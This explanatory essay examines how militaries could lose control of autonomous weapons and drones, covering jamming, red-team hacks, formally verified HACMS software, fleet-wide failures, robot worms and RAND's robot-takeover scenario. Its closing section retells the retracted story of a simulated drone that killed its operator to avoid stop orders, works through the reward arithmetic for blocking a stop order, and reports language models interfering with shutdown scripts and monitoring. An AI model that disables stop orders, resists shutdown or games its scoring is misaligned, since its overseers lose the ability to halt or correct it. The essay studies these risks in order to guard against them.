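In *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be*, Stanovych (2026) takes the view that electronic warfare can neither shoot down nor redirect these drones. Successful jamming may therefore only change who gets hit. Russia seems willing to accept that. An army that wanted to spare civilians would have to treat a drone attacking at random as a loss of control, even if the army had cut the link on purpose.

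Optical fibre is harder to attack than radio. Many drones at the front now trail a thin fibre that carries the pilot's commands and the video, and radio jamming has little effect on it. Russia increased the range of these drones from about 7 km in early 2025 to between 50 and 60 km by the end of the year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's new tactics*. Within that range, an army can keep its drones secure without giving up the ability to recall them, but a Shahed flies much too far for a cable.

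Satellite links work over long distances, but they make an army depend on the company or government that runs them. Russia had begun using Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, on some attack drones. On February 1, 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine, which soon reduced Russia's ability to hit supply routes far behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Because SpaceX ran the service, it could cut the connection without breaking any encryption.

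An army could also keep a much narrower link that carries only an order to stop. An attacker who forged that order could make the drone abandon its mission but couldn't choose a new target for it. However, if the enemy jams the link, a drone that attacks unless ordered to stop can't be stopped. Designers could instead make the drone attack only while it keeps receiving permission. Jamming would then make it hold fire, which is safer for everyone nearby but gives the enemy an easy way to defeat the weapon.

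## The helicopter that testers could not hack: proving weapon software correct

Encryption protects a drone's command link only if the software at both ends is secure, and the Pentagon's testers have often found that the software in American weapons is not. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed test reports from 2012 to 2017. In nearly every major programme that had reached operational testing, testers had found weaknesses that could put the weapon's mission at risk. In one case, two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day.

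DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent much of the same period trying to build software without such weaknesses. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme ran from 2012 to 2017 and produced a helicopter that professional hackers could not take over, even when the engineers let them run their own programs on board. The engineers used formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that software meets a stated specification. This is probably the best technical defence against takeover that anyone has demonstrated on a real aircraft. But the proofs covered only part of the helicopter's software, and such proofs would not have stopped a Patriot from shooting down the Tornado in 2003.

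### What the Pentagon's testers could do

Most of the testers' methods were basic. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Others looked up default passwords on the internet, which worked because nobody had changed them after installing commercial software. One team could watch the operators' screens while manipulating the system. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

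The operators often failed to notice the testers. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. Another rebooted a system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. On one system, an intrusion detector correctly identified the testers, but its warning was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it.

GAO withheld the names of the systems, and its definition of a weapon programme includes radios and satellites, so "full control" may not have meant the ability to fire anything. The weapons were still in development, and contractors may have fixed some of the flaws before delivery. But one programme had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the next test team used the same flaws to take control. Officials blamed a contractor's error.

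Some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic because the testers had received more access and information than an enemy would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that an enemy has advantages too, such as months or years to work on one weapon. One test team had only 41 hours. The testers' argument is stronger. Enemies also get hold of weapons and study them, as Iran did with the RQ-170 and Ukraine with the Molniya. Some officials who told GAO that their systems were secure had never had them assessed.

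Engineers usually patch each flaw after somebody finds it, but this is slow for weapons. One programme was supposed to install patches within 21 days of their release, but fully testing a patch could take months. A faulty update that would only annoy email users could be catastrophic in an aircraft. The Pentagon issued or revised at least 15 policies on the problem from 2014 onwards, and Congress told it to assess every weapon by the end of 2019. But GAO warned that weapons designed under the new rules might take many years to reach the field.

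### Removing a whole class of errors

In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues call the usual method "patch and pray". They helped rebuild the HACMS aircraft and wanted to keep common flaws out of the software entirely.

Many of these flaws are memory errors. Suppose a program sets aside space for 100 characters and receives 150. If the programmer forgot to include a check, the extra 50 overwrite whatever is stored next, which may include information about what the computer should do next. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can make the computer run their own program. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers broke into a car this way, using a CD with a specially encoded song that played perfectly.

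Testing can't rule out such errors, because nobody can try every possible input. A proof can cover every input at once, much as a proof in geometry covers every triangle.

HACMS assumed an attacker who knew everything about the aircraft, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, concentrated on remote attacks because these can strike many machines at once over a wide area. Hackers would need attacks of this kind to cause a "bug apocalypse".

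### How seL4 keeps programs apart

The kernel, the core of an operating system, has unrestricted access to the computer's memory and devices, so an error in it can undo every other precaution. Researchers in Australia designed seL4 as a microkernel, which does only the few jobs that need such access and leaves everything else to separate programs. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, few enough for a complete proof.

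The kernel uses capabilities to keep programs separate. A capability is like a key to one resource, such as a region of memory or a message channel, and it limits what its holder can do with that resource. A program without the right capability cannot use the resource at all.

The quadcopter that DARPA's researchers used for their early experiments shows how this works. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe its mission computer, which handles communications and the camera while a separate computer flies the aircraft. In simplified form, the mission computer has four components with these permissions:

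| Component | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Radio | Exchange messages with the encryption component |
| Camera | Exchange messages with the encryption component |
| Encryption | Check that commands are genuine and send them to the flight link |
| Flight link | Pass commands to the computer that flies the aircraft |

If P is the complete set of permissions, then the property "the camera can never write to the flight link" is:

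(camera, write, flight link) ∉ P

The symbol ∉ means "is not in". A computer can check this automatically by looking through the set.

It is much harder to prove that the running machine will always obey P. The seL4 team wrote a precise description of everything the kernel may do and proved that, under this description, no program can gain more authority than P gives it or change data that P does not allow it to change. The proof shows that if the system obeys P before a call to the kernel, it also obeys P afterwards. The same therefore holds for any sequence of calls, however long.

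The team also proved that the kernel's code, written in the language C, never does anything outside the description:

behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours in the description

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. If the description contains no case in which the camera writes to the flight link, the code contains none either. A further proof covers the binary instructions that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust that the compiler translated the C code correctly.

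But the camera can still send messages to the encryption component, and an error in that component might let the camera influence the flight indirectly. The engineers wrote the component in a safer language than C, but they did not fully prove it correct.

### Rebuilding the two aircraft

That language was Ivory, developed by the company Galois. A compiler turns Ivory programs into C code, but the language rules out many of the mistakes that C allows. Every array has a fixed length, for example, and programmers can't do arithmetic on memory addresses. Other tools used a model of the whole system to generate the code that connects its components. A system of this size contains tens of thousands of capabilities and related objects, so a person setting them up by hand would probably make mistakes.

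The researchers first tried all this on the quadcopter, where they rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They then moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter about 32 feet long that can fly itself or carry pilots. Its mission computer alone ran 87,000 lines of code on Linux, an ordinary operating system.

Boeing's engineers first put all the old mission software into a single compartment on top of seL4. This added no security, but it let them divide the software into several compartments and then replace the most critical ones with new code. They left the camera software on Linux and assumed it had flaws an attacker could use. The flight computer also kept a commercial operating system that had not been proved correct. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.

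Klein and colleagues compare the process to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. Boeing's engineers did most of the work, although they were not specialists in formal verification. This makes it more credible that the arms industry could use the method.

### Six weeks with the source code

DARPA hired a "red team" of professional hackers to attack both aircraft before the work began and again after each of the three phases.

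| Stage | What the red team had | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | Six weeks, with all documents and source code | Took control of both aircraft |
| Phase 1, quadcopter | The same, with wireless attacks only | Found no way in |
| Phase 2, both aircraft | The same, plus administrator rights in the camera's compartment | Destroyed the camera software but could not get out of the compartment |
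| Final helicopter flights | Malware on a USB device and in the camera software | Compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight |

The attacks on the original software show how complete a takeover can be. The red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves. They broke into the helicopter within an hour and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. DARPA reports that Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune to such attacks. The aircraft were unarmed, but the red team came much closer to full control than any attack confirmed in Ukraine.

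Phase 2 was the hardest test of the separation. The red team had administrator rights inside the camera's compartment, as if they had already broken into it, and could run any program there. They attacked the quadcopter from that compartment while it was flying. The camera software failed completely, but the aircraft kept flying normally.

The best-known helicopter flight took place in February 2017 near Mesa, Arizona. One attack came from a compromised USB device plugged into a socket that normally held a drive for recording flight data. Another used malicious camera software to try to divert the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Both failed. Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot aboard, who did not touch the controls, while DARPA says two pilots were aboard during its in-flight test.

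This is strong evidence, because the red team had the access that GAO's programme officials had called unrealistic and still could not take over. But the test excluded jamming and attacks on the hardware, and it lasted only six weeks, whereas an enemy might spend years. In its final report, the red team said only that the aircraft was resilient against "most forms of attack".

DARPA (2025) says that nobody has hacked the system since. Probably few people have had the chance to try hacking the helicopter, but DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacking conference on August 6, 2021, according to a mailing list post by seL4 developer Gernot Heiser (2021). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how hackers got into a version with conventional software through its camera, overwrote its encryption keys and flew it back to their own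 base. Nobody managed this with the verified version. A conference challenge adds only a little to the red team's result, but it shows why the separation matters, because the hackers reached the controls through the camera.

### The price of a proof

The proof of seL4 runs to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of code. According to Fisher and colleagues, the kernel took two person-years to design and write and 11 to prove correct, and the tools took another nine to develop. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives a total of about 25 person-years and thinks it could repeat the work in fewer than ten. The air-vehicle part of HACMS cost US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. seL4 was slightly slower than a similar kernel without a proof, taking 227 processor cycles to send a message between programs,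 compared with 206.

Klein and colleagues argue that this is worth the effort. They count 20 person-years for seL4 and its proofs, against six for a comparable unverified kernel. They estimate that the strictest traditional certification would have taken more than 45 and given weaker evidence. They helped build seL4, so these estimates call for some caution. But their best point, that engineers can prove the kernel correct once and then use it in many vehicles, doesn't depend on them. They say the remaining proof work takes weeks for a system that suits the method.

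Proving all of a large weapon's software correct would take far more work. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years for 10,000 lines, a proof for the F-35's 20 million lines would take about 22,000 person-years. One study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide in 2006, so all of them would have had to work on the F-35 alone for more than four years. The real figure would probably be higher, because programs that run at the same time can interact in an enormous number of ways.

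### What the proof does not cover

Software can meet its specification and still do the wrong thing. Patriot's description of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, so a proof that its computer applied that description correctly would not have saved the Tornado.

But verification might have helped at Dhahran. To prove that Patriot's tracking window stayed close enough to a missile, engineers would have had to state how far the clock could drift. The proof would have failed for long running times. The engineers could then have corrected the clock or specified how many hours the system could run, a limit the Army never gave its crews.

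A proof also depends on assumptions about the computer. HACMS assumed the hardware was correct. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a presentation on seL4, lists other gaps: nobody had yet verified the kernel's start-up code, the proof treated memory hardware only in outline, and it did not rule out information leaking through the timing of operations.

Such gaps can hide real errors. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. According to Fisher and colleagues, these were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. The verified middle of the compiler had none of the bugs that Regehr found in its competitors, but engineers still needed to test everything outside the proof.

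The HACMS engineers also had to assume that any command with valid credentials was legitimate, even an order to crash, so an attacker who stole those credentials would control the aircraft. The proofs could not show that the aircraft's sensor readings were accurate either. In the last phase, the engineers added a verified geofence, a small program that overrides the others to keep the aircraft inside a set area. The kernel protects the geofence from tampering by other programs, but if the boundary relies on satellite navigation, spoofed signals could still shift it.

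The helicopter's camera could also influence its flight through a legitimate channel. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the camera could lock onto a spot on the ground, calculate its coordinates and guide the helicopter into an orbit around it. An attacker inside the camera's compartment could not rewrite the flight software but could send false coordinates, which the mission software then had to check. If the check missed an error, the Little Bird might have circled the wrong place, but on an armed drone the same channel could carry the position of a target.

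Learned target recognition is therefore the largest gap for autonomous weapons. An engineer can state exactly which component may write to flight control, but nobody knows how to state, in terms of pixels, which pictures show a propane tank or a soldier trying to surrender. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green noted in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that an enemy could design inputs to fool neural networks, and that there was no known solution. Researchers can prove narrower facts about some networks, such as that tiny changes to a given picture won't change the answer, but this doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

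Designers could assume that the network will fail, as the HACMS engineers did with the camera. The network would propose a target, and a small verified program would release the weapon only if the target was inside the permitted area, the mission's time limit had not passed and no order to stop had arrived. This program could not check what the target was, but it would enforce those limits even if the network made a mistake or an attacker had taken it over. The same separation should help against an AI system that tries to get round its limits, since the red team tried much the same thing from inside the camera's compartment.

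### After HACMS, and proofs written by AI

Later work has made it easier to add such safeguards to existing designs. Cofer (2022) describes tools from a successor programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, that insert filters, monitors and gates into a model of a system and link each one to evidence that it meets a requirement. DARPA has also applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, adds that Congress directed the Pentagon to study these methods. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*, the kernel's uses include aerospace and defence, but many products cannot be made public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many armed systems rely on it.

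AI could reduce the cost considerably. Much of the expense of seL4 was the labour of writing proofs, and AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer checks. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. If AI reduced the labour a hundredfold, the 22,000 person-years for the F-35 would fall to 220, which a major fighter programme could easily fund.

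That saving is hypothetical and would apply only to writing the proofs. People would still have to decide what the software should do and describe it precisely, which was one reason seL4 took so much more work than CompCert. They would also need accurate models of the hardware. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify existing code, which includes most of the software in today's weapons, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together.

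If AI also wrote the specification, a valid proof might not show that the weapon is safe. An AI system could prove that a gun never turns outside its permitted arc, but if the specification sets that arc at 360 degrees, the gun can turn in any direction. At Lohatlha, someone who knew where the other crews were standing would have had to check the permitted arc.

If proofs took little work to produce, it could be reasonable to demand verification of more than the kernel, starting with the command link, the geofence and the software that controls firing. These parts are fairly small, and engineers can say precisely what they should do. Even then, an autonomous weapon as a whole would not be provably safe.

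## One flaw in many machines: faulty updates and robot worms

If nobody can prove a whole weapon safe, some weapons will be deployed with flaws. A flaw in one weapon can cause an accident, but a "bug apocalypse", like the mass fratricide that worries Scharre, would require hundreds or thousands of weapons to fail together. The risk therefore depends heavily on how likely their failures are to share a cause.

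### The same average, a much worse day

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. On average, one drone fails per day. If one failure doesn't make another more likely, the daily number stays close to that average. The chance that no drone fails on a given day is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance that ten or more fail is about one in nine million, so such a day would come about once every 25,000 years.

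Now suppose that all the failures come from one shared flaw, which appears on one day in a thousand. The average is still one failure per day, because 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1. But on 999 days nothing happens, and on the other day the whole fleet fails. The chance of at least one such day in a year is:

1 − 0.999^365 ≈ 31%

Real fleets are somewhere in between, and even a small shared risk matters.

| Cause of the failures | Average failures per day | Chance that ten or more fail on a given day | A bad day |
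|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1 | About 1 in 9 million | A handful of drones |
| One shared flaw | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | All 1,000 |
| 90% independent, 10% shared | 1 | About 1 in 10,000 | All 1,000 |
| Four software versions, each with its own flaw | 1 | About 1 in 250 | Usually 250 |

An army that tested its drones one at a time would measure the same failure rate in all four fleets.

The arithmetic also understates the risk by treating the day a flaw appears as random. Patriot's clock error became dangerous in 1991 because the Gulf War kept missile batteries running for days. War brings long operating hours, jamming and unfamiliar places, so a hidden flaw is especially likely to appear when most of the weapons are armed.

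### The CrowdStrike update

The clearest real case of a shared flaw is the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024. The American security company sent out a faulty file that put more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of crashes and restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company tests each new version of the program extensively, but it also sends out small files that describe new methods of attack, so that the program can recognise them without a full update.

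CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a miscount. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of description with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every file had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts anything, so the program never looked up the missing value. The July file had a specific criterion in that field. When the program tried to look up the 21st value, it read past the end of its list into invalid memory and crashed Windows.

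Several precautions failed to catch this. CrowdStrike's tests used the wildcard too. A separate program, the validator, checked the new file, but it was also written for 21 values, so it missed the mistake. The program on customers' machines didn't check the length of its own list. CrowdStrike also hadn't tried the file on a small group of machines first.

A computer that crashes whenever it starts can't reliably download a fix, so technicians had to repair many by hand. By July 29, ten days later, the number of Windows machines online with the software was back to about 99% of its usual level.

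CrowdStrike stresses that the file was configuration data, not code. But weapons also depend on data that an army may want to change overnight, such as Patriot's description of an anti-radiation missile or a drone's list of target types. An error in such a list might not crash anything, and the drones could keep working but attack the wrong objects.

### Fighters and boats that stopped

The F-22 failure that Scharre cites was smaller, but it involved armed forces. In February 2007, a group of the fighters left Hawaii for Japan on the F-22's first overseas deployment. Several hours into the flight, at the international date line, their navigation and communications systems failed, and restarting the systems didn't help, according to Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007). Tanker aircraft flying with the fighters led them back to Hawaii.

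Accounts disagree about how many fighters turned back. Scharre gives eight and FlightGlobal gives 12, while Johnson's Air Force article, *Raptors arrive at Kadena*, mentions only the ten that later reached Japan. The cause is also uncertain. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* attributes the failure to the switch in longitude from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east. A program that subtracted one reading from the next without allowing for this switch would calculate that the aircraft had flown almost all the way round the world in an instant. This explanation is plausible, but the Air Force confirmed only a software problem in the navigation system and refused to discuss locations.

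The F-22 failure at the International Date Line seems to have been more serious than the "minor issue" an Air Force general called it. The repair took only about 48 hours, but a whole group of the world's most advanced fighters had been unable to navigate at once. Don Shepperd, a retired general, said in a CNN interview reproduced in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* that the fuel systems had failed too, and that the pilots could have been in serious trouble in bad weather or without the tankers. The tankers could help because they were a different type of aircraft without the flaw.

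Machines can also share a weak point outside their own software. Reuters' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* reports that a worldwide Starlink outage in August 2025 left two dozen of the US Navy's uncrewed boats adrift off California for almost an hour. Three months earlier, according to a critical blog post, Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled during an attempt to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's software. The post adds that crews worked until nine the next morning towing them ashore. Idling was presumably the boats' safe state, but drifting boats were a hazard to the other vessels in the exercise.

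### Robots that could infect each other

A worm is a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine on its own. On September 20, 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that would let a worm spread among robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the flaw affected two four-legged models and two humanoid ones. Somebody within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then find and infect others nearby. The demonstration the researchers published only restarted a robot.

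They had first contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On September 29, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. A year later, Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) relayed a report that independent researchers had still not documented a public patch.

In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed a second way for an infection to pass between Unitree's G1 humanoids. This time the company cooperated, fixing the part of the flaw in its cloud service within about two months and paying Laflamme $5,000, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). The flaws inside the robot are harder to fix. Laflamme warned that an attacker could switch off the collision detection of a machine weighing about 90 pounds. He had tested the infection on only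 two robots in one room.

How far a worm would spread depends on how close together the robots are. If each infected robot infects two others on average, the tenth round of infection alone reaches 2^10, or 1,024, robots. If the average is 0.5, the outbreak dies out after about two robots in total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). The 2025 flaw could be exploited from up to about 30 metres away. Unitree (2026) reported shipping more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and according to Humanoid.guide's report, 74% of those sales went to universities, research institutions and individual developers. Most of these robots are probably too far apart for a worldwide outbreak, and nobody seems to have reported an outbreak of any size. Drones stored in one depot or flying in a swarm would be much easier to infect.

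An attacker doesn't need a worm if every robot already connects to the same server. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how, in early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his new DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller and, with help from an AI coding assistant, accidentally gained access to thousands of other people's. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) puts the number at about 7,000 and reports that the flaw allowed remote control as well as access to cameras and microphones. Unlike the CrowdStrike, F-22 and boat failures, which stopped machines, this flaw would have let a stranger control machines that still worked. DJI then fixed it.

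### RAND's "robot insurgency"

Writing for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warned in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that a single hack or software update could turn some more capable future robots into "a kind of robot insurgency". In their most detailed scenario, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads to keep the emergency services out. About a million people live or work in the area.

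Retellings have often broadened the warning. The Sociable's *A cyberattack or software update could trigger a robot insurgency* (2025) suggested that even an innocent buggy update, like CrowdStrike's, could start the insurgency. That comparison is the magazine's own. RAND's paper is mainly about takeover, in which an enemy state or a rogue AI agent uses an update or a hack to give robots malicious instructions. The attacker would need general AI, as capable as a person at any intellectual task. The robots would need to move freely, handle objects skilfully and carry computers powerful enough to run it. Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

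The first step of the scenario is believable, since the Unitree and DJI cases show that one weakness can expose many robots. The later steps are much harder. The paper refers to "millions" of robots, but its count includes driverless vehicles and drones of every kind. Someone would also have to supply the bombs, and few of today's machines could pick one up and carry it to an oil tank.

Military weapons already carry explosives, which removes one of those obstacles. RAND's paper deliberately excludes robots that an enemy might build for war. It also doesn't examine LaBossiere's scenario, in which an army loses control of its own armed fleet.

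### From a stopped fleet to an attacking one

Random errors are much more likely to stop a machine than to make it do something organised. An accidental bug won't make a delivery robot plan to blow up a port. But a weapon's makers have already written the software for finding and attacking targets, so an error could cause an organised attack just by changing which targets the weapon selects.

Even so, the weapons would need fuel, ammunition, working sensors and something to attack. Suppose a targeting flaw appears across the fleet of 1,000 drones when 10% are armed and in the air, 30% of those have friendly troops within range, and half of those drones hit someone:

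1,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 15

These percentages are invented, but they show why the size of a fleet is a poor estimate of the damage. Fifteen hits on an army's own soldiers would be a limited disaster. If the flaw appeared during a massed attack, with every drone in the air, the same calculation would give 150 hits. After that, single-use drones would be used up, and the others would need people to refuel and rearm them unless the army had automated that work too.

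A fleet that only stops working can also get people killed. An army that relied on drones to hold a front line would be nearly defenceless if they all shut down during an enemy attack, much as the soldiers at Dhahran were when the Patriot system failed to fire.

### Releasing updates in stages

After the July 2024 failure, CrowdStrike began sending each new file to a small group of machines first, then to larger and larger groups, pausing at each stage to watch for problems. The faulty file crashed machines almost as soon as they used it, so a small first group would very likely have revealed the error. CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they install the files. An army could also update its drones in stages, starting with ten, then 100, then the rest.

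Slower flaws could still get through. Patriot's clock took about 20 hours to become dangerous, and an F-22 could have flown near its base for years without crossing the date line. A shared flaw that appears on one day in a thousand has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a ten-day trial, however many drones take part. So a good trial has to include unusual conditions as well as many machines.

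The larger drawback is delay, because drones still waiting for a security fix remain open to attack. An enemy who captures an updated drone could also compare its software with the old version to find the flaw. AI has made the choice harder by finding weaknesses faster. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reported that some of the hurried patches for such weaknesses had caused failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a run of outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and elsewhere, some apparently caused by routine updates and patches. The US government said it had no sign that they were linked. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials warned that pressure to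 fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

RAND's paper proposes that robots should accept updates only while stationary and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would prevent mid-mission changes and make remote hijacking harder. But drones far from a station would have to wait for urgent fixes. And if every station took its files from the same server, a bad update could still reach the whole fleet within a day or so.

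### Rollback and signatures

Rollback means returning to the last version of the software that worked. The machine keeps a copy of it and, ideally, restores it automatically if the new version fails to start. The part that does this has to be separate from the part being updated, or one error could disable both. An attacker who can trigger a rollback may be able to restore an old version with a known weakness. Rollback also can't undo an attack that a drone has already made.

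A digital signature lets a robot detect forged updates. The manufacturer uses a secret key to calculate a code from the update, and the robot checks that code with a matching public key. Someone who takes a robot apart can get only the public key, which can't create signatures. Unitree's design lacked this protection. According to the US government's vulnerability database, NVD (2026), an outsider could obtain the material used to protect the company's updates, alter an update and have the robot trust it. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442*, the security advisory behind the entry, recommends signatures. The database noted that there was no publicly documented way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge.

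Checking a signature takes little computation, but anyone who steals the secret key can sign an update for the whole fleet. A signature also proves only where an update came from. CrowdStrike's July file really did come from CrowdStrike, so a signature would not have stopped it.

The United States has also restricted robots by country of origin. According to the law firm Steptoe, a 2026 measure added all foreign-produced advanced robots to the Federal Communications Commission's list of equipment considered a security risk, unless the Pentagon exempts them. This may make it harder for a foreign government to misuse a manufacturer's updates, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes like the F-22 and CrowdStrike failures, which both came from American companies.

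### Varied software

One flaw is less likely to disable a whole fleet if the machines don't all run the same software. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working. An army could similarly buy its drones from several suppliers.

Using several versions is expensive because the army would have to develop, test and maintain each one separately, and train people to use them all. Having more versions also makes it more likely that something will go wrong somewhere. In the example with four versions, part of the fleet fails about four times as often as when all the drones share a single flaw, though usually only 250 drones fail at a time.

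That estimate optimistically assumes that the four versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains the result with a model by Eckhardt and Lee, in which some problems are hard for everyone.

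Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together on one input in a million. But suppose all the failures occur among the hardest 1% of inputs, and each program fails on a tenth of those. Each still fails on one input in 1,000 overall, since 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Both fail together on:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

That is one input in 10,000, or 100 times as often as independence would predict.

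AI could make the problem worse. If rival suppliers write their software with the same model, or with models trained on much the same code, their drones may have the same flaws. Ghanem cites two 2026 studies that repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents and found that the programs often failed together. He hypothesizes that this also happens when AI models write, defend and test the same software, but he has not yet measured it.

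Ghanem proposes using different suppliers and also different kinds of check, including conventional analysis tools and formal verification. A simple check that a list had 21 entries would have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, no matter who had written the program. But when a drone has to recognise a soldier trying to surrender, the hard cases are likely to be much the same for every supplier.

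## Self-liberation: the rogue drone story and AI agents that resisted limits

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that had killed its own operator so nobody could call off its attacks. He soon admitted that no such simulation had taken place. People still use the story as an example of self-liberation, LaBossiere's third route out of control, and it also describes a real design mistake. Since 2025, language models have interfered with shutdown scripts and monitoring software to finish their work, though none of those models controlled a weapon.

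### A drone that never flew

The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…* quotes the conference report. The imaginary drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a person gave the final "go" or "no-go". In training, the drone earned points for each site it destroyed. In Hamilton's telling, no-go decisions kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

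On June 2, the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, added a correction to its report. In it, Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokeswoman also denied that the service had run such a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) found no further details about who had devised the thought experiment. The War Zone reasonably questioned whether Air Force headquarters would know about an obscure virtual test at Hamilton's base, but Hamilton himself said that the Air Force had never run the experiment.

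Specialists doubted the story from the start. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, didn't think the events could have happened as Hamilton described them, according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone*. Scharre told the same outlet that systems trained by trial and error often do surprising things, but usually because they follow their instructions too literally or find a loophole in the scoring. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris, in which the player loses when the falling bricks pile up to the top. The program paused the game just before the last brick fell, so it never lost.

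The story also has a gap in its logic. If the drone needed a "go" before each strike, killing the operator would have stopped it from striking and earning points. The story works only if the drone may attack unless somebody stops it, which puts the human "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". The simulation would also have had to include an operator and a tower that the drone could destroy, because a system that learns by trial and error cannot discover the benefits of an action that its simulator doesn't offer.

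Hamilton said the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible, and he was right at least about the incentive.

### Ten points for a strike

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for a completed strike and none if the operator stops it, and that a stop order has a 50% chance of arriving. The drone's expected score is:

Leave the order alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

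Disable the order: 10

The possibility of a stop order therefore lowers the drone's average score by 5 points, which it can regain by blocking the order. In general, the gain from blocking is the chance of being stopped multiplied by the value of the strike. This incentive exists for any system that picks the action with the highest expected score and has some way to block the order, even if it doesn't fear shutdown or resent its operator.

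Penalties would deter the drone only if the designers thought of every way to block an order and penalized each one heavily enough. A 20-point penalty for killing the operator would leave the drone with 10 − 20 = −10, which is worse than 5, but destroying the tower would still earn it the full 10. The 20-point penalty would also be too small if a particularly valuable target were worth 100 points, because blocking the order would then gain the drone 50.

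The War Zone asked why the designers penalized attacks on friendly forces when they could have made such attacks impossible, for example with a geofence. A physical or software barrier outside the scoring system doesn't depend on the designers choosing the right penalty.

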